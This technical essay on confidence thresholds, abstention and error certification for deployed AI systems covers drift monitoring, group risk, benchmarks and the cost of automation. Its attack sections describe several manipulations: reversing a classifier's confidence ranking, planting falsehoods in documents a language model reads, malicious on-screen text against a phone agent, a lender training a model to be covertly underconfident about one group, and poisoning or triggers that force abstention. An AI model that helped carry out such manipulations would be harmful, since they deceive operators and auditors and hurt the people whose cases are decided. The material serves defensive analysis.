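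Some monitors instead track the average error rate since deployment, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). A long good record then hides a recent change. If a system has given 100,000 answers at an error rate of 0.01% and the rate rises to 0.1%, the average takes another 12,500 answers to double.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) bounds the system's selective risk at every moment, rather than only raising an alarm. The bound is the sum of the target, an allowance for drift, and a margin that shrinks as the system gives more answers. It holds only if the operator sets the drift allowance high enough. The margin also depends on unspecified constants. If the main constant were 1, the margin would fall to 0.1 percentage points after about six million answers.

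All of these monitors detect a change from errors that have already happened. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) acknowledges that stronger guarantees about the future would need assumptions about where a change comes from or how fast it grows.

### When labels come late or not at all

A lender may learn only after months that it should have refused a loan. If labels arrive 90 days late, the system in the table gives another 247,000 answers before the alarm, about 247 of them wrong. Some errors are never discovered. If people notice only half of all errors and the operator doesn't correct for this, a rise in the error rate to 0.1% looks like a rise to 0.05%, and the same alarm takes more than five times as long to go off.

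Monitors that need no labels can react much sooner, but they detect changes in the inputs or outputs, not errors. Saeed and colleagues tested several on simulated streams in which 200 familiar cases were followed by 200 from a changed source. A monitor that measured how much inputs differed from familiar ones detected nearly all shifts to a new subject, after about a dozen cases.

The same monitor, and all those that tracked confidence, caught at most 1% of changes in how often each answer was the correct one, because each input still looked familiar and the model was as confident as before. A test that counted how often the model gave each answer caught 95–99% of these changes after about 36 cases, but gave false alarms in 6–10% of unchanged streams. Those changes were large, with some news topics becoming 10 or 100 times as common as others. A rise from 0.1% to 2% would be harder to detect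 in the test's 50-case windows. An operator who knows which type of case to watch can count those cases directly. In the scanner example, about four of 200 answers would be for cases from the new scanner, compared with the 0.2 expected from the calibration set.

An alarm also has to lead to a response that works. When one sounded, Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold. For exam questions from an unfamiliar collection, this lowered the selective risk of a 4-billion-parameter model from 16.0% to only 12.5%, and 84% of the streams still missed the 10% target. Many of the model's wrong answers passed the stricter threshold because the model was confident in them.

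The safer response is to stop answering and recalibrate, which requires new labelled cases. When Salem and colleagues moved a Llama model to a new set of questions, 25 labelled cases were too few to certify any threshold for a 10% error rate. With 50, the system could answer 28% of the questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%. For a target error rate of 0.1%, each recalibration requires at least 2,995 error-free answers from the new source.

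### What an average hides about small groups

Even if the cases don't change, a certificate limits only the average error rate over all answers. If that limit is α, a group that makes up a share π of the answers can have an error rate as high as α/π. With a limit of 0.1%, a group that makes up 0.1% of the answers could get a wrong answer every time.

Raising the confidence threshold can increase a small group's error rate even as the overall rate falls. Suppose a system gives 990,000 answers to a large group, 900 of them wrong, and 10,000 to a small group, 100 of them wrong. A stricter threshold removes 200,000 of the large group's answers, including 800 errors, and 5,000 of the small group's answers, all of them right. Overall selective risk falls from 0.1% to 0.025%, but the small group's error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, because all 100 of its wrong answers had confidence above the new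 threshold.

A separate threshold for each group protects against this and against changes in the mix of groups. Salem and colleagues divided the science questions equally into easy, medium and hard, then raised the share of hard questions in the test to half. With one threshold, three models missed the 10% target in 15%, 32% and 47% of 500 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, they missed it in 11%, 0% and 0%.

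Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the single threshold missed the target in 31–39% of splits and the separate thresholds in 2–7%. The single threshold also failed in 9–11% of splits when the mix stayed the same, although it was certified to fail in at most 5%. They blame this on the small calibration set. The method also tests 100 thresholds at the full δ and keeps the loosest that passes, without the correction needed for testing so many.

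Protecting every group at once lowers coverage. Salem and colleagues certified each difficulty level separately, with a stricter δ because they ran several tests, and applied a fallback threshold to the remaining questions. Coverage fell from 85% to 48% for the Qwen model and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

When the target error rate is very low, the main obstacle is the number of labels needed. To certify ten groups at 0.1%, with 95% confidence that all ten certificates are right, an operator needs 5,296 error-free answers from each group. If a group makes up 0.1% of the answers, the operator has to search about 5.3 million answers to find that many.

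*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) proposes controlling a weighted average of the groups' error rates when some groups are too small to certify separately. Rare groups then count for more than their share of the cases, which limits their error rates more tightly, but a single group's rate can still be well above the average. If ten groups have equal weight, an average of 0.1% still allows one of them an error rate of 1%.

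If the operator can recognise a rare group, sending all its cases to a person is often simpler. In the scanner example, this would have removed 0.1% of the answers at first and 2% later, and selective risk would have stayed at 0.02%.

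## Inputs built to make a wrong answer look certain

A certificate limits the average error rate over cases that arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses the cases. As Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations*, someone who finds a single input that gets a wrong answer above the threshold can submit it repeatedly.

Suppose a system has a selective risk of 0.1%. An attacker who tries ordinary inputs and can tell which answers are wrong will find an error after about a thousand answers on average. If the risk is one in a million, the search takes about a million answers. The lower risk slows the attacker down but doesn't limit the harm afterwards. Once a tenth of all answers are wrong answers to the input the attacker found, selective risk is at least 10% in both cases. A safety margin for a changing mix of cases doesn't help much either, because an input that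 was one in a million is now one in ten, which makes it 100,000 times as common.

Attackers can also build inputs rather than wait to find them. Goldwasser and colleagues mention spammers who get explicit images past automatic filters with crude distortions, such as a large coloured rectangle. Most research, however, concerns changes too small for a person to notice.

### Reversing the confidence ranking

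*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes an image classifier's confidence without changing its answers, which are the usual target. A classifier's confidence reflects how far an image lies from the boundary where the answer would change. The attack moves correctly classified images towards that boundary and misclassified images away from it, so the classifier becomes less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones.

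The attack was tested on SelectiveNet, a classifier that learns during training when to abstain, using small photographs in ten categories. The attack changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range.

| Network inside SelectiveNet | Accuracy on all images | Coverage | Selective risk before | Selective risk under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.5% | 77.8% | 0.67% | 8.3% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | 64.8% | 0.12% | 8.0% |

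This is close to the worst possible result. If the answers don't change, an attacker can at most move all the wrong ones above the threshold, so selective risk is at most μ/φ, the base error rate divided by coverage. For VGG16 that is 6.46% / 77.8%, or 8.3%. Out of 10,000 images, the model would get 646 wrong. The system would accept about 52 of those without the attack and nearly all of them with it. Under attack, the system would have a lower error rate, 6.5%, if it answered every image.

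By the same bound, less accurate models are more vulnerable to this attack. A model that is wrong on 5% of inputs may reach a selective risk of 0.1% by answering only 60% of them. Reversing its confidence ranking could raise that risk to 8.3%. If the model were wrong on only 0.15% of inputs, the risk could rise to 0.25% at most. High accuracy therefore gives some protection against this attack, but none against an attack that also changes the model's answers.

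The attack doesn't change accuracy over all inputs, so Galil and El-Yaniv argue that an operator who monitors accuracy would notice nothing. But with VGG16, an operator who checks a random sample of the accepted answers would find errors twelve times as often as before the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv compared the same share of images before and after the attack, whereas in a system with a fixed threshold, coverage would probably change too, which could serve as a warning.

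The attack did similar damage on ImageNet. On the 20% of images where the EfficientNet network was most confident, nearly all its answers were wrong. The area under its risk-coverage curve rose from 0.069 to 0.553, close to 0.558, the worst possible value at its accuracy.

These results are for an attacker who knows the model completely. When Galil and El-Yaniv used ten other networks as stand-ins for EfficientNet, the area rose to 0.185 with changes of the same size and to 0.301 with changes up to ten times larger. The attacker must also know which answers are wrong, though they could make a good guess using another accurate model. Someone who wants to ruin a lender wouldn't need to know this, because they could raise the system's confidence whenever it approves a loan.

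Averaging several networks helped against very small changes. With a limit of 0.05% of the colour range, the area rose from 0.070 to 0.269 for a single network and from 0.063 to 0.134 for a group of ten. With a limit of 0.5%, it rose to 0.555 for the single network and 0.511 for the group, so averaging lost most of its advantage.

### What an attacker could do to a language model

A language model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and the agreement between its samples all depend on the text it receives, so an attacker who writes part of that text, such as a web page or an attached document, can influence all three. The image experiments don't show how easily an attacker could raise a language model's confidence in a wrong answer.

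Checking whether samples agree catches errors that vary between samples, but a falsehood planted in a document is the same for every sample. If the model repeats it 99% of the time, ten samples will all repeat it in 90% of cases, giving a semantic entropy of zero. A second model that reads the same document may well repeat the falsehood too, in which case the two models' errors are correlated even if their training was very different.

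The wording of a request can have a similar effect without any planted falsehood. In *HACK*, realistic requests that were not meant to cause errors still led Mistral to give wrong answers with high certainty on about 3.6% of the Natural Questions items it knew the answers to. At that rate, someone free to choose the question would find such an error after trying about 28 of these items on average. *HACK* used a lenient cut-off for certainty, and a stricter one would make the search longer.

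### Training against attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one network trained this way and concluded that it was not significantly more robust to their attack. In their results, the training did help against very small changes. When changes were limited to 0.05% of the colour range, the area rose to 0.145, compared with 0.292 without adversarial training. The training did not help against changes ten times larger.

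*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six earlier forms of adversarial training on the same kind of small photographs. It allowed changes of up to 8/255 of the colour range (about 3%), six times the limit in the SelectiveNet test. Methods that kept more answers right under attack were not reliably better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. In one comparison, three strong methods could answer only 18–26% of the attacked images at a selective risk of 5%.

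Their own method, evidential adversarial training, has the network output an amount of evidence e_c, zero or more, for each label c. The probability of a label is then

p_c = α_c / (sum of α over all labels), where α_c = e_c + 1.

With ten labels and no evidence, each label gets a probability of 10%. With 90 units of evidence for one label and none for the others, that label gets 91%. Training rewards evidence for the right label on ordinary images and penalises any shift in the logarithms of the α values when an attacker alters the image. Sournac and colleagues prove that if each logarithm moves by at most ρ, each probability changes by at most a factor of e^(2ρ). At ρ = 0.1, a probability of 1% could grow to at most 1.2%. But training only discourages such shifts, so the proof doesn't limit how much the probabilities can change for a new image.

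The method ranked answers better under attack than earlier methods did, and it raised coverage at 5% risk, meaning that 5% of the answers given are wrong. With the simplest preparation of the training images, it was right on 88.2% of ordinary images and 55.4% of attacked ones. The area under its risk-coverage curve was 0.028 on ordinary images and 0.134 on attacked ones. A perfect ranking at 55.4% accuracy would give 0.119, so most of the remaining risk came from the number of wrong answers rather than from how they were ranked. Even with a perfect ranking, the system could answer at most 58% of the attacked images at 5% risk.

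This robustness comes with worse performance when nobody is attacking. Galil and El-Yaniv's ordinary ResNet18 was right on 95.0% of the same kind of photographs, and its area was 0.0065, about a quarter of the adversarially trained network's 0.028. To reach an error rate of 0.1%, the ordinary network would have to abstain on at least about 5% of photographs, and the adversarially trained one on at least about 12%. The actual difference in coverage depends on how well each network ranks its answers at that target. The comparison is also rough because the two networks have different designs.

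The test may also overstate the protection. The main attack was designed to change answers, not to make wrong answers confident. A second attack changed fewer answers, yet every method had a higher area under a related curve that counts errors as a share of all inputs. More of the wrong answers must therefore have ranked above right ones in confidence. Unlike Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, neither was designed to reverse the ranking.

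### Why spotting an altered input is no easier

A system that may abstain can handle an altered input by detecting the alteration and passing the case to a person, even if it can't answer correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly.

Suppose a system answers an original input x correctly and, for any alteration of size up to ε, either answers correctly or abstains. One can then construct a classifier that never abstains on these inputs and is right for any alteration of size up to ε/2:

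1. Take the altered input. If the system answers it, give that answer.
2. If the system abstains, search within a distance of ε/2 for any input that it does answer, and give that answer instead.

The search always succeeds because the original x lies within ε/2 and the system answers it. Any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the system's answer to it must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes of ε.

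The construction can be used to check claims about detectors, although the search would take far too long on a large neural network to produce a usable classifier. Evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits the robustness of classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does, and the construction needs no additional data. Under this construction, a detector that withstands changes of 8/255 on 90% of images implies a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255 on 90% of them. The best classifier at the time managed about 79% on the ten-category photographs without extra training data. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

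The theorem counts an abstention on an unaltered input as a failure, so it doesn't rule out a system that abstains often. A system that answered half of all unaltered images correctly and never gave a wrong answer under attack would imply a classifier that was robust on half of them, and such classifiers exist. The theorem does make high coverage implausible. Answering more than about 79% of those photographs correctly while withstanding changes of 8/255 would imply a better classifier than the best one Tramèr cites.

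### A guarantee against any input

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that abstention can protect against inputs of any kind, including ones that look nothing like the training data. The system first learns a rule h from labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the training data, then chooses a batch of test inputs. The system sees the whole batch, without labels, before it decides which inputs to answer:

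1. Look for another rule that agrees with h on nearly all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch.
2. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no such rule is left.

If h were still wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the search would not have stopped, because the true rule would agree with h on the training examples and disagree with it on the batch. This lets the method catch an attacker who repeats one error, since a thousand copies of an input on which plausible rules disagree stand out even if a single copy may look ordinary.

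The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The right answers must follow the same rule in training and in use, the batch must be available before the system answers, and the true rule must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. With n training examples and n test inputs, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is that with high probability

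(share of ordinary inputs refused) + (wrong answers as a share of the batch) ≤ √(d/n).

For d = 10, a limit of 0.1% requires n to be about ten million. If the test inputs came from the same distribution as the training examples, the limit would be d/n and 10,000 examples would be enough. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can avoid the square root in general. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its size, so the number of examples required is impractically large.

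Coverage depends on how much of the batch comes from the attacker. The share of the batch refused is at most the share of ordinary inputs refused plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. If a fifth of the batch comes from the attacker, the distance is at most 20%, so the system refuses at most slightly more than a fifth of the batch. If nearly all of the batch comes from the attacker, the system may have to refuse nearly everything. The guarantee limits errors as a share of all inputs, including refused ones, so selective risk can be much higher when the system refuses most of the batch.

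Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a total of errors and refusals below roughly √η. Guaranteeing a total of 0.1% would require a rule that errs on about one in a million inputs.

The two theories don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about when the attacker acts. Tramèr's attacker studies the finished system and then alters an input. In the other setting, the attacker commits to a whole batch of inputs before the system chooses which to answer. A system that answers each input immediately, using a fixed threshold, is in the first and weaker position. Work that can wait, such as a nightly review of insurance claims, could be processed in batches so that the system chooses after the attacker has committed.

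### Provoked abstention

A model can also be made underconfident on purpose. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the example of a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to be unsure about them, so the system sends them to a slow and demanding review. The records show few rejections, and the model appears cautious.

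Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would work in *Confidential Guardian* by retraining models to report low confidence for a chosen group while still favouring the right answer. The last column shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Group given low confidence | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | Calibration gap before and after |
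|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a loan be repaid? | Under 35, credit score below 600, borrowing for home improvement | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9, 2.9 |
| Is income above $50,000? | Married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1, 2.3 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7, 17.3 |

In the loan example, the model was trained toward 60% confidence in the chosen group, although it was right about 94% of the time there. A confidence threshold of 80% would send almost the whole group to review. An accuracy audit would find nothing, but a calibration check would expose the lender because the model is right much more often than its confidence implies.

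Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit of calibration. The auditor supplies labelled cases, and the company uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets it prove the result without revealing its model. The audit checks each confidence level separately because a small group barely affects the average. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application and 333 seconds per face photograph. At that rate, 10,000 loan applications would take 70 minutes, and 10,000 photographs would take more than a month. The audit can miss poor calibration if the auditor's data contain too few people from the group, and a poor result doesn't prove intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident.

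Attackers can also make a system abstain on many inputs by corrupting its training data or adding a trigger to the inputs, as Lorenz and colleagues (2023) showed in work cited by Rabanser and colleagues. Suppose an attack lowers coverage from 60% to 50% of a million cases. People then review another 100,000 cases. If they get 1% of them wrong, they add 1,000 errors, while a system with a selective risk of 0.1% makes only 100 fewer. The longer queue also pressures the operator to lower the threshold, which lets more wrong answers through. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee limits how many ordinary inputs an attacker can make the system refuse, but only if the training data are sound.

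## How much work can still be automated at very low error targets

At a selective risk of about 1% or less, image classifiers and a phone agent have handled between 38% and 86% of their inputs. There is much less evidence for a target of 0.1%, and none of the results below establishes that rate. The share of work a system can automate at a strict target depends largely on how accurate its model is without abstention.

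### Measured operating points

The table lists several operating points, each a single position on a risk-coverage curve. For each one, it gives the number of wrong answers among those the system accepted and the highest selective risk compatible with that count at 95% confidence, using the exact binomial bound. The 2017 results come from Geifman and El-Yaniv, the later results on photographs from *ShiftGuard*, those on the phone agent from Feng and colleagues, those on diagnoses from Jiang and colleagues, and those on factual questions from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Most of the counts were converted from published percentages. The list is a selection because few studies from 2025 and 2026 report coverage at an error rate of 1% or below.

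| Task | Date | Base error | Coverage | Wrong / accepted | Selective risk | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 1,000 categories, five guesses allowed | 2017 | over 6% | 59% | 280 / 14,840 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| The same, stricter threshold | 2017 | over 6% | 38% | 81 / 9,520 | 0.85% | 1.0% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 2017 | 6.5% | 79% | 36 / 3,930 | 0.92% | 1.2% |
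| Photographs in ten categories | Nov 2026 | 7.1% | 70% | 43 / 7,000 | 0.61% | 0.79% |
| The same, stricter threshold | Nov 2026 | 7.1% | 50% | 8 / 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.29% |
| Actions on a phone | Apr 2026 | not given | 90% | 26 / 967 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| The same, stricter threshold | Apr 2026 | not given | 86% | 6 / 922 | 0.65% | 1.3% |
| Hard factual questions (Gemini 4 Carbon) | Oct 2026 | at most 41% | 63% | 137 / 1,894 | 7.2% | 8.3% |
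| Ultra-rare diseases (Exomiser) | Aug 2026 | 87% | 10% | 67 / 94 | 71% | 79% |

The bounds assume that the cases are independent and that the threshold was chosen before anyone saw the test results. Each assumption fails somewhere in the table, so some of the true bounds are higher.

The first row shows a landmark result from 2017, when Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a guaranteed error rate of 2% on ImageNet at almost 60% coverage. The guarantee was somewhat optimistic, because their formula gives a bound of about 2.3% at the stated confidence of 99.9%, based on about 269 errors among the 14,845 images accepted in the half of the data used for calibration. Coverage at the same target fell from 59% to 26% when only the network's first guess counted.

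Halving the target error rate to 1% reduced the ImageNet network's coverage by about a third. Coverage fell less steeply on the ten-category photographs in *ShiftGuard*, where reducing it from 70% to 50% cut the error rate by almost three quarters. The *ShiftGuard* network is small and took only 47 minutes to train, so its results don't show the best that image classifiers can do. The 2017 network did slightly better on the same collection at around 80% coverage.

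The most trusted half of the 10,000 images contained 54% of the network's right answers and 1.1% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 47. By the formula for the error floor, a model with this base error needs a ratio of 76 to reach a selective risk of 0.1%, and 762 to reach 0.01%. A model with a base error of 1%, whose score separated right from wrong answers equally well, would have a selective risk of about 0.02% at roughly the same coverage. But a more accurate model's errors may be harder to spot, so its ratio might be lower.

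The choice of score mattered most at strict error targets. When *ShiftGuard* combined two confidence measures with the distance between an image and typical members of its predicted class, the top half contained 34 errors instead of 8. At 90% coverage, the two scores gave almost the same number of errors, 286 and 281. A developer who compared them only at 90% coverage could therefore have chosen the score with about four times as many errors in the top half.

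The study certified a much higher error rate than it observed. With 1,000 calibration images and a correction for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, it certified an error rate of at most 5% at 85% coverage, while the actual rate on the test images was 2.05%. Even if a threshold had accepted 500 of the calibration images with no errors, the bound would have been about 1.7%. The 0.16% in the table was therefore measured on a test set and could not have been guaranteed beforehand.

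No row supports a target of 0.1%. A system would have had to give at least 2,995 answers without an error to support it, and every system that gave more answers than that made at least eight errors. The best confidence scores Cacioli measured for language models also fall short, with about two errors in 157 answers. Some clinical systems that decide cases alone have longer records.

### Tasks where most answers are wrong

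A strict error target leaves little to automate when the model is usually wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studied the identification of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. The main model ranked the right molecule first for 13.1% of the spectra. Even with a perfect confidence score, it could answer at most 13.3% of cases at a 1% error rate.

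When applied to this model, the 2017 algorithm could guarantee an error rate for the first-ranked molecule only on a small subset of the spectra. Coverage rose to 87% when an answer counted as right if the correct molecule was anywhere in the top 20, and the allowed error rate was 50%. A chemist might find such a list useful but would still have to make the final identification. A stronger model helped more than a new score could have. A transformer network ranked the right molecule first for 17.4% of the spectra, which raises the maximum coverage at a 1% error rate to 17.6%.

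The pattern is the same for rare diseases, where Exomiser had an error rate of 71% even among the 94 patients in its most confident tenth. Many of these patients share a disease, so they are not fully independent. Jiang and colleagues allowed for this and found a 95% interval of 57% to 82% for the error rate.

They also built their own system, which compares a patient's findings with published disease profiles. It was right in 25.6% of ultra-rare cases overall and in 74–81% of the tenth it was most confident about. Some of this accuracy may come from overlap between the patient records and the profiles, because overall accuracy fell to 5.2% under a stricter control for shared publications. They estimate that certifying 80% accuracy at 10% coverage would take about 26,600 ultra-rare cases, while the whole collection has 4,780.

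An error rate of 20–30% would be far too high for a system that acts alone, but it may be acceptable for one that suggests what a specialist should look at first. In a test that used the same threshold for all patients, however rare their disease, 29% of the suggestions the system endorsed were wrong. Of these wrong suggestions, 73% still named a disease caused by the right gene, so the next laboratory test would often have been the right one. But advice to relatives could have been wrong, because two diseases caused by the same gene can be inherited differently.

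Coverage was also very uneven. The system endorsed its suggestion for 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen recorded findings, but for none of the 217 patients with only one or two. Its accuracy for that second group was 19.4%, not much worse than the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. The confidence score tends to grow with the number of findings, so patients at an early stage of diagnosis can't qualify. A system can thus average 10% coverage and still automate nothing for some groups.

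### What current language models answer when they may decline

*AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks short factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tool, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define two scores from the shares of questions that the model gets right (c), gets wrong (i), answers partially (p) or declines (a):

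net score: N = c − i

hallucination rate: H = i / (p + i + a) = i / (1 − c).

The hallucination rate is easily mistaken for selective risk, but it counts wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not get right, not of those it answered. The two scores together determine c and i. Substituting i = H(1 − c) into the first formula gives

c = (N + H) / (1 + H).

The best net score on version 1.1 of the test belongs to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with 54 out of a possible 100 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Google had released the model only to selected users when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared at the end of October. With N = 0.54 and H = 0.11:

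c = 0.65 / 1.11 = 58.6%

i = 0.11 × 41.4% = 4.6%

coverage = c + i = 63%

selective risk = 4.6% / 63.1% = 7.2%.

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, and each model is asked each one once. Gemini therefore gave about 1,894 answers and got 137 wrong. Because the two published scores are rounded, the selective risk could be anywhere from about 6.8% to 7.6%.

Partial answers add more uncertainty, because the calculation treats them as if the model had declined to answer. If 3% of the questions got a partial answer, such as "25" where the right figure is 24.8, coverage would be 66%. Selective risk would be 6.9% if partial answers are harmless and 11.4% if they count as errors.

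A model that answers more questions correctly can still be less suitable for unsupervised work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model, but its net score was only 46, which implies that it got 22% wrong. It answered about 90% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. An operator with a good confidence score for each answer might get more out of Fable than out of Gemini by withholding doubtful answers. The test doesn't measure this, because it records each model's results only at that model's own abstention rate.

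Those operating points have improved quickly. When the test first came out in 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 36% of the questions right and a net score of 4.8. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 67% of the questions and got 46% of those wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has almost the same coverage and less than a sixth of the error rate, even though the company has since removed the easiest questions from the test.

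Even so, 7% is far above a strict target. If Gemini's share of right answers stayed the same, its hallucination rate would have to fall from 11% to 1.4% to reach a selective risk of 1%, and to 0.14% to reach 0.1%. The lowest published hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. If that model got 40% to 60% of the questions right, 2.6% to 5.7% of its answers were wrong.

These figures overstate the error rate in everyday use because the questions are hard by design. Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy. This selection leaves out most of the questions that a model would have answered correctly but keeps those that cause errors.

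Suppose 3% of a million everyday questions are as hard as those in the test, and Gemini answers all the others and gets 0.05% of them wrong. It would make about 1,370 errors on the hard questions and 485 on the easy ones, for a selective risk of 0.19%. About three quarters of the errors would come from the hard 3%. The true proportions are unknown, and a lawyer or doctor who consults a model mainly about difficult points may face an error rate much closer to the test's. Everyday requests also rarely tell the model to decline when in doubt.

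### How targets tighten for agents

An AI agent carries out a task as a series of actions, and a single bad one can spoil the whole task. If each of n steps has an independent probability ε of a fatal error, the task fails with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 0.01% per step, a task of 1,000 steps fails 9.5% of the time if errors are independent. Fewer tasks fail if errors cluster in a few of them. In either case, the failure rate cannot exceed the number of steps times the error rate per step, which is 10% here. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors would reduce the failure rate to about 1%.

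| Steps in the task | Failure rate at 0.01% error per step | Error per step for a 1% failure rate | Error-free steps to certify that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.001% | about 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

An operator who can judge the outcome of a whole task needs far fewer labels than the last column shows. By the zero-error rule, 299 tasks completed without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, however many steps each task has. The agent still has to carry out all the steps, but a person only has to check 299 results. This works for a booking or a computer program with a clear specification, but less well if an action did harm that the final result doesn't show, such as sending a private document to the wrong person.

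The phone agent in the first table shows how far current systems are from such rates. In the CORA system of Feng and colleagues, a separate model estimates the risk of each tap, swipe or typed entry, and the system blocks the action if the risk is above a threshold. In a test of 1,075 steps, at the strictest of five fixed thresholds, the agent carried out 922 (85.8%), and six of those actions were harmful. Feng and colleagues report this as 0.56% of all steps, which is 0.65% of those carried out.

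At that rate, a 20-step task would include a harmful action about 12% of the time. Abstentions also compound, so if blocked steps fell at random, only about 5% of 20-step tasks would finish without one. The real share should be higher because blocked steps probably cluster around payments, permissions and messages. For half of all 1,000-step tasks to run without interruption, coverage per step would have to be 99.93%.

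Conformal risk control, with harmful actions limited to 5% of all steps, gave a looser threshold. Coverage rose to 90%, and harmful actions rose from 6 to 26, or 2.4% of all steps, well within the limit. Feng and colleagues consider this the better operating point. A user who cares mainly about harm might disagree, because allowing 45 more actions more than quadrupled the number of harmful ones.

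Another experiment used the same threshold but had a second model decide how to handle the blocked actions. The agent carried out 93.3% of the steps, but the harm rate was 5.67%, above the limit. The second model had probably released some actions that the first had blocked. The calibration covered only the first model's decisions, so its guarantee did not extend to the whole system.

On a separate benchmark of 150 tasks built around misuse, malicious on-screen text and likely mistakes, about 5% of the actions the agent carried out were harmful. Like the hard factual questions, these tasks make ordinary use look more dangerous than it is. But an attacker who can put text on the screen may be able to create such situations at will.

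### When low coverage still pays

Low coverage is no reason in itself to reject a system. Let h be the cost of having a person decide a case, m the cost of running and checking the system per answer, and L the cost of an error. Let r be the error rate of people on the cases that the system would answer, and R its selective risk. Each case that the system takes over then saves, on average,

h − m + (r − R) · L.

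If the system makes fewer errors than people on the same cases, automation pays at any L as long as m is below h. If it makes more, automation pays only when an error costs less than (h − m)/(R − r). Suppose a person's decision takes five minutes and costs $5, and people recheck a tenth of the system's answers, which adds $0.50 per answer. With a selective risk of 0.1% and a human error rate of 0.05%, automation pays if an error costs less than $9,000. An error on most refund requests would cost less than that, but a missed tumour would cost more. The human error rate has to be measured on the cases the system answers, because people may also find those easier than average.

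An operator considering a lower threshold should apply the formula only to the answers that the lower threshold would add. In *ShiftGuard*, the first 5,000 images contained 8 errors, the next 2,000 contained 35, and the next 1,000 contained 55. If people made no errors on such images, automating the first group would save money as long as an error cost less than about $2,800. The limit is about $260 for the second group and about $80 for the third. The average error rate at 80% coverage is only 1.2%, but 5.5% of the last 1,000 answers were wrong.

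The remaining cases can also take longer, because someone who takes over a withheld case may have to read what the system has already done or wait for a handover. The table assumes a million cases a year at five minutes each, or about 83,000 hours of work, and again assumes that people recheck a tenth of the answers.

| Coverage | Hours saved if withheld cases take no longer | Hours saved if each takes one more minute |
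|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67,500 | 65,800 |
| 60% | 45,000 | 38,300 |
| 20% | 15,000 | 1,700 |
| 10% | 7,500 | −7,500 |
| 1% | 750 | −15,750 |

If withheld cases take no extra work, even 1% coverage saves time. If each one takes an extra minute, the system breaks even at about 18% coverage and adds work below that. At low coverage, nearly every case takes the extra minute, and the few automated cases don't save enough time to make up for it.

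Abstention can also make people's decisions worse. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2025) in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system withheld its prediction than when they had no system at all. The clinicians seem to have read the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The formula then needs an added cost for each withheld case. If withholding a prediction makes an error 0.1 percentage points more likely and an error costs $9,000, the added cost is $9 per withheld case, more than the whole cost of the original decision.

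Certification also takes labor, and lower coverage doesn't reduce it. At five minutes per label, certifying a target of 0.1% takes about 250 hours, 0.01% takes 2,500 and 0.001% takes 25,000. In the example with a million cases, 10% coverage and no extra minute, automation saves 7,500 hours a year, which is more than the first two targets require. At 0.001%, it would take more than three years to recover the labeling time, and the operator would have to leave the system unchanged throughout.

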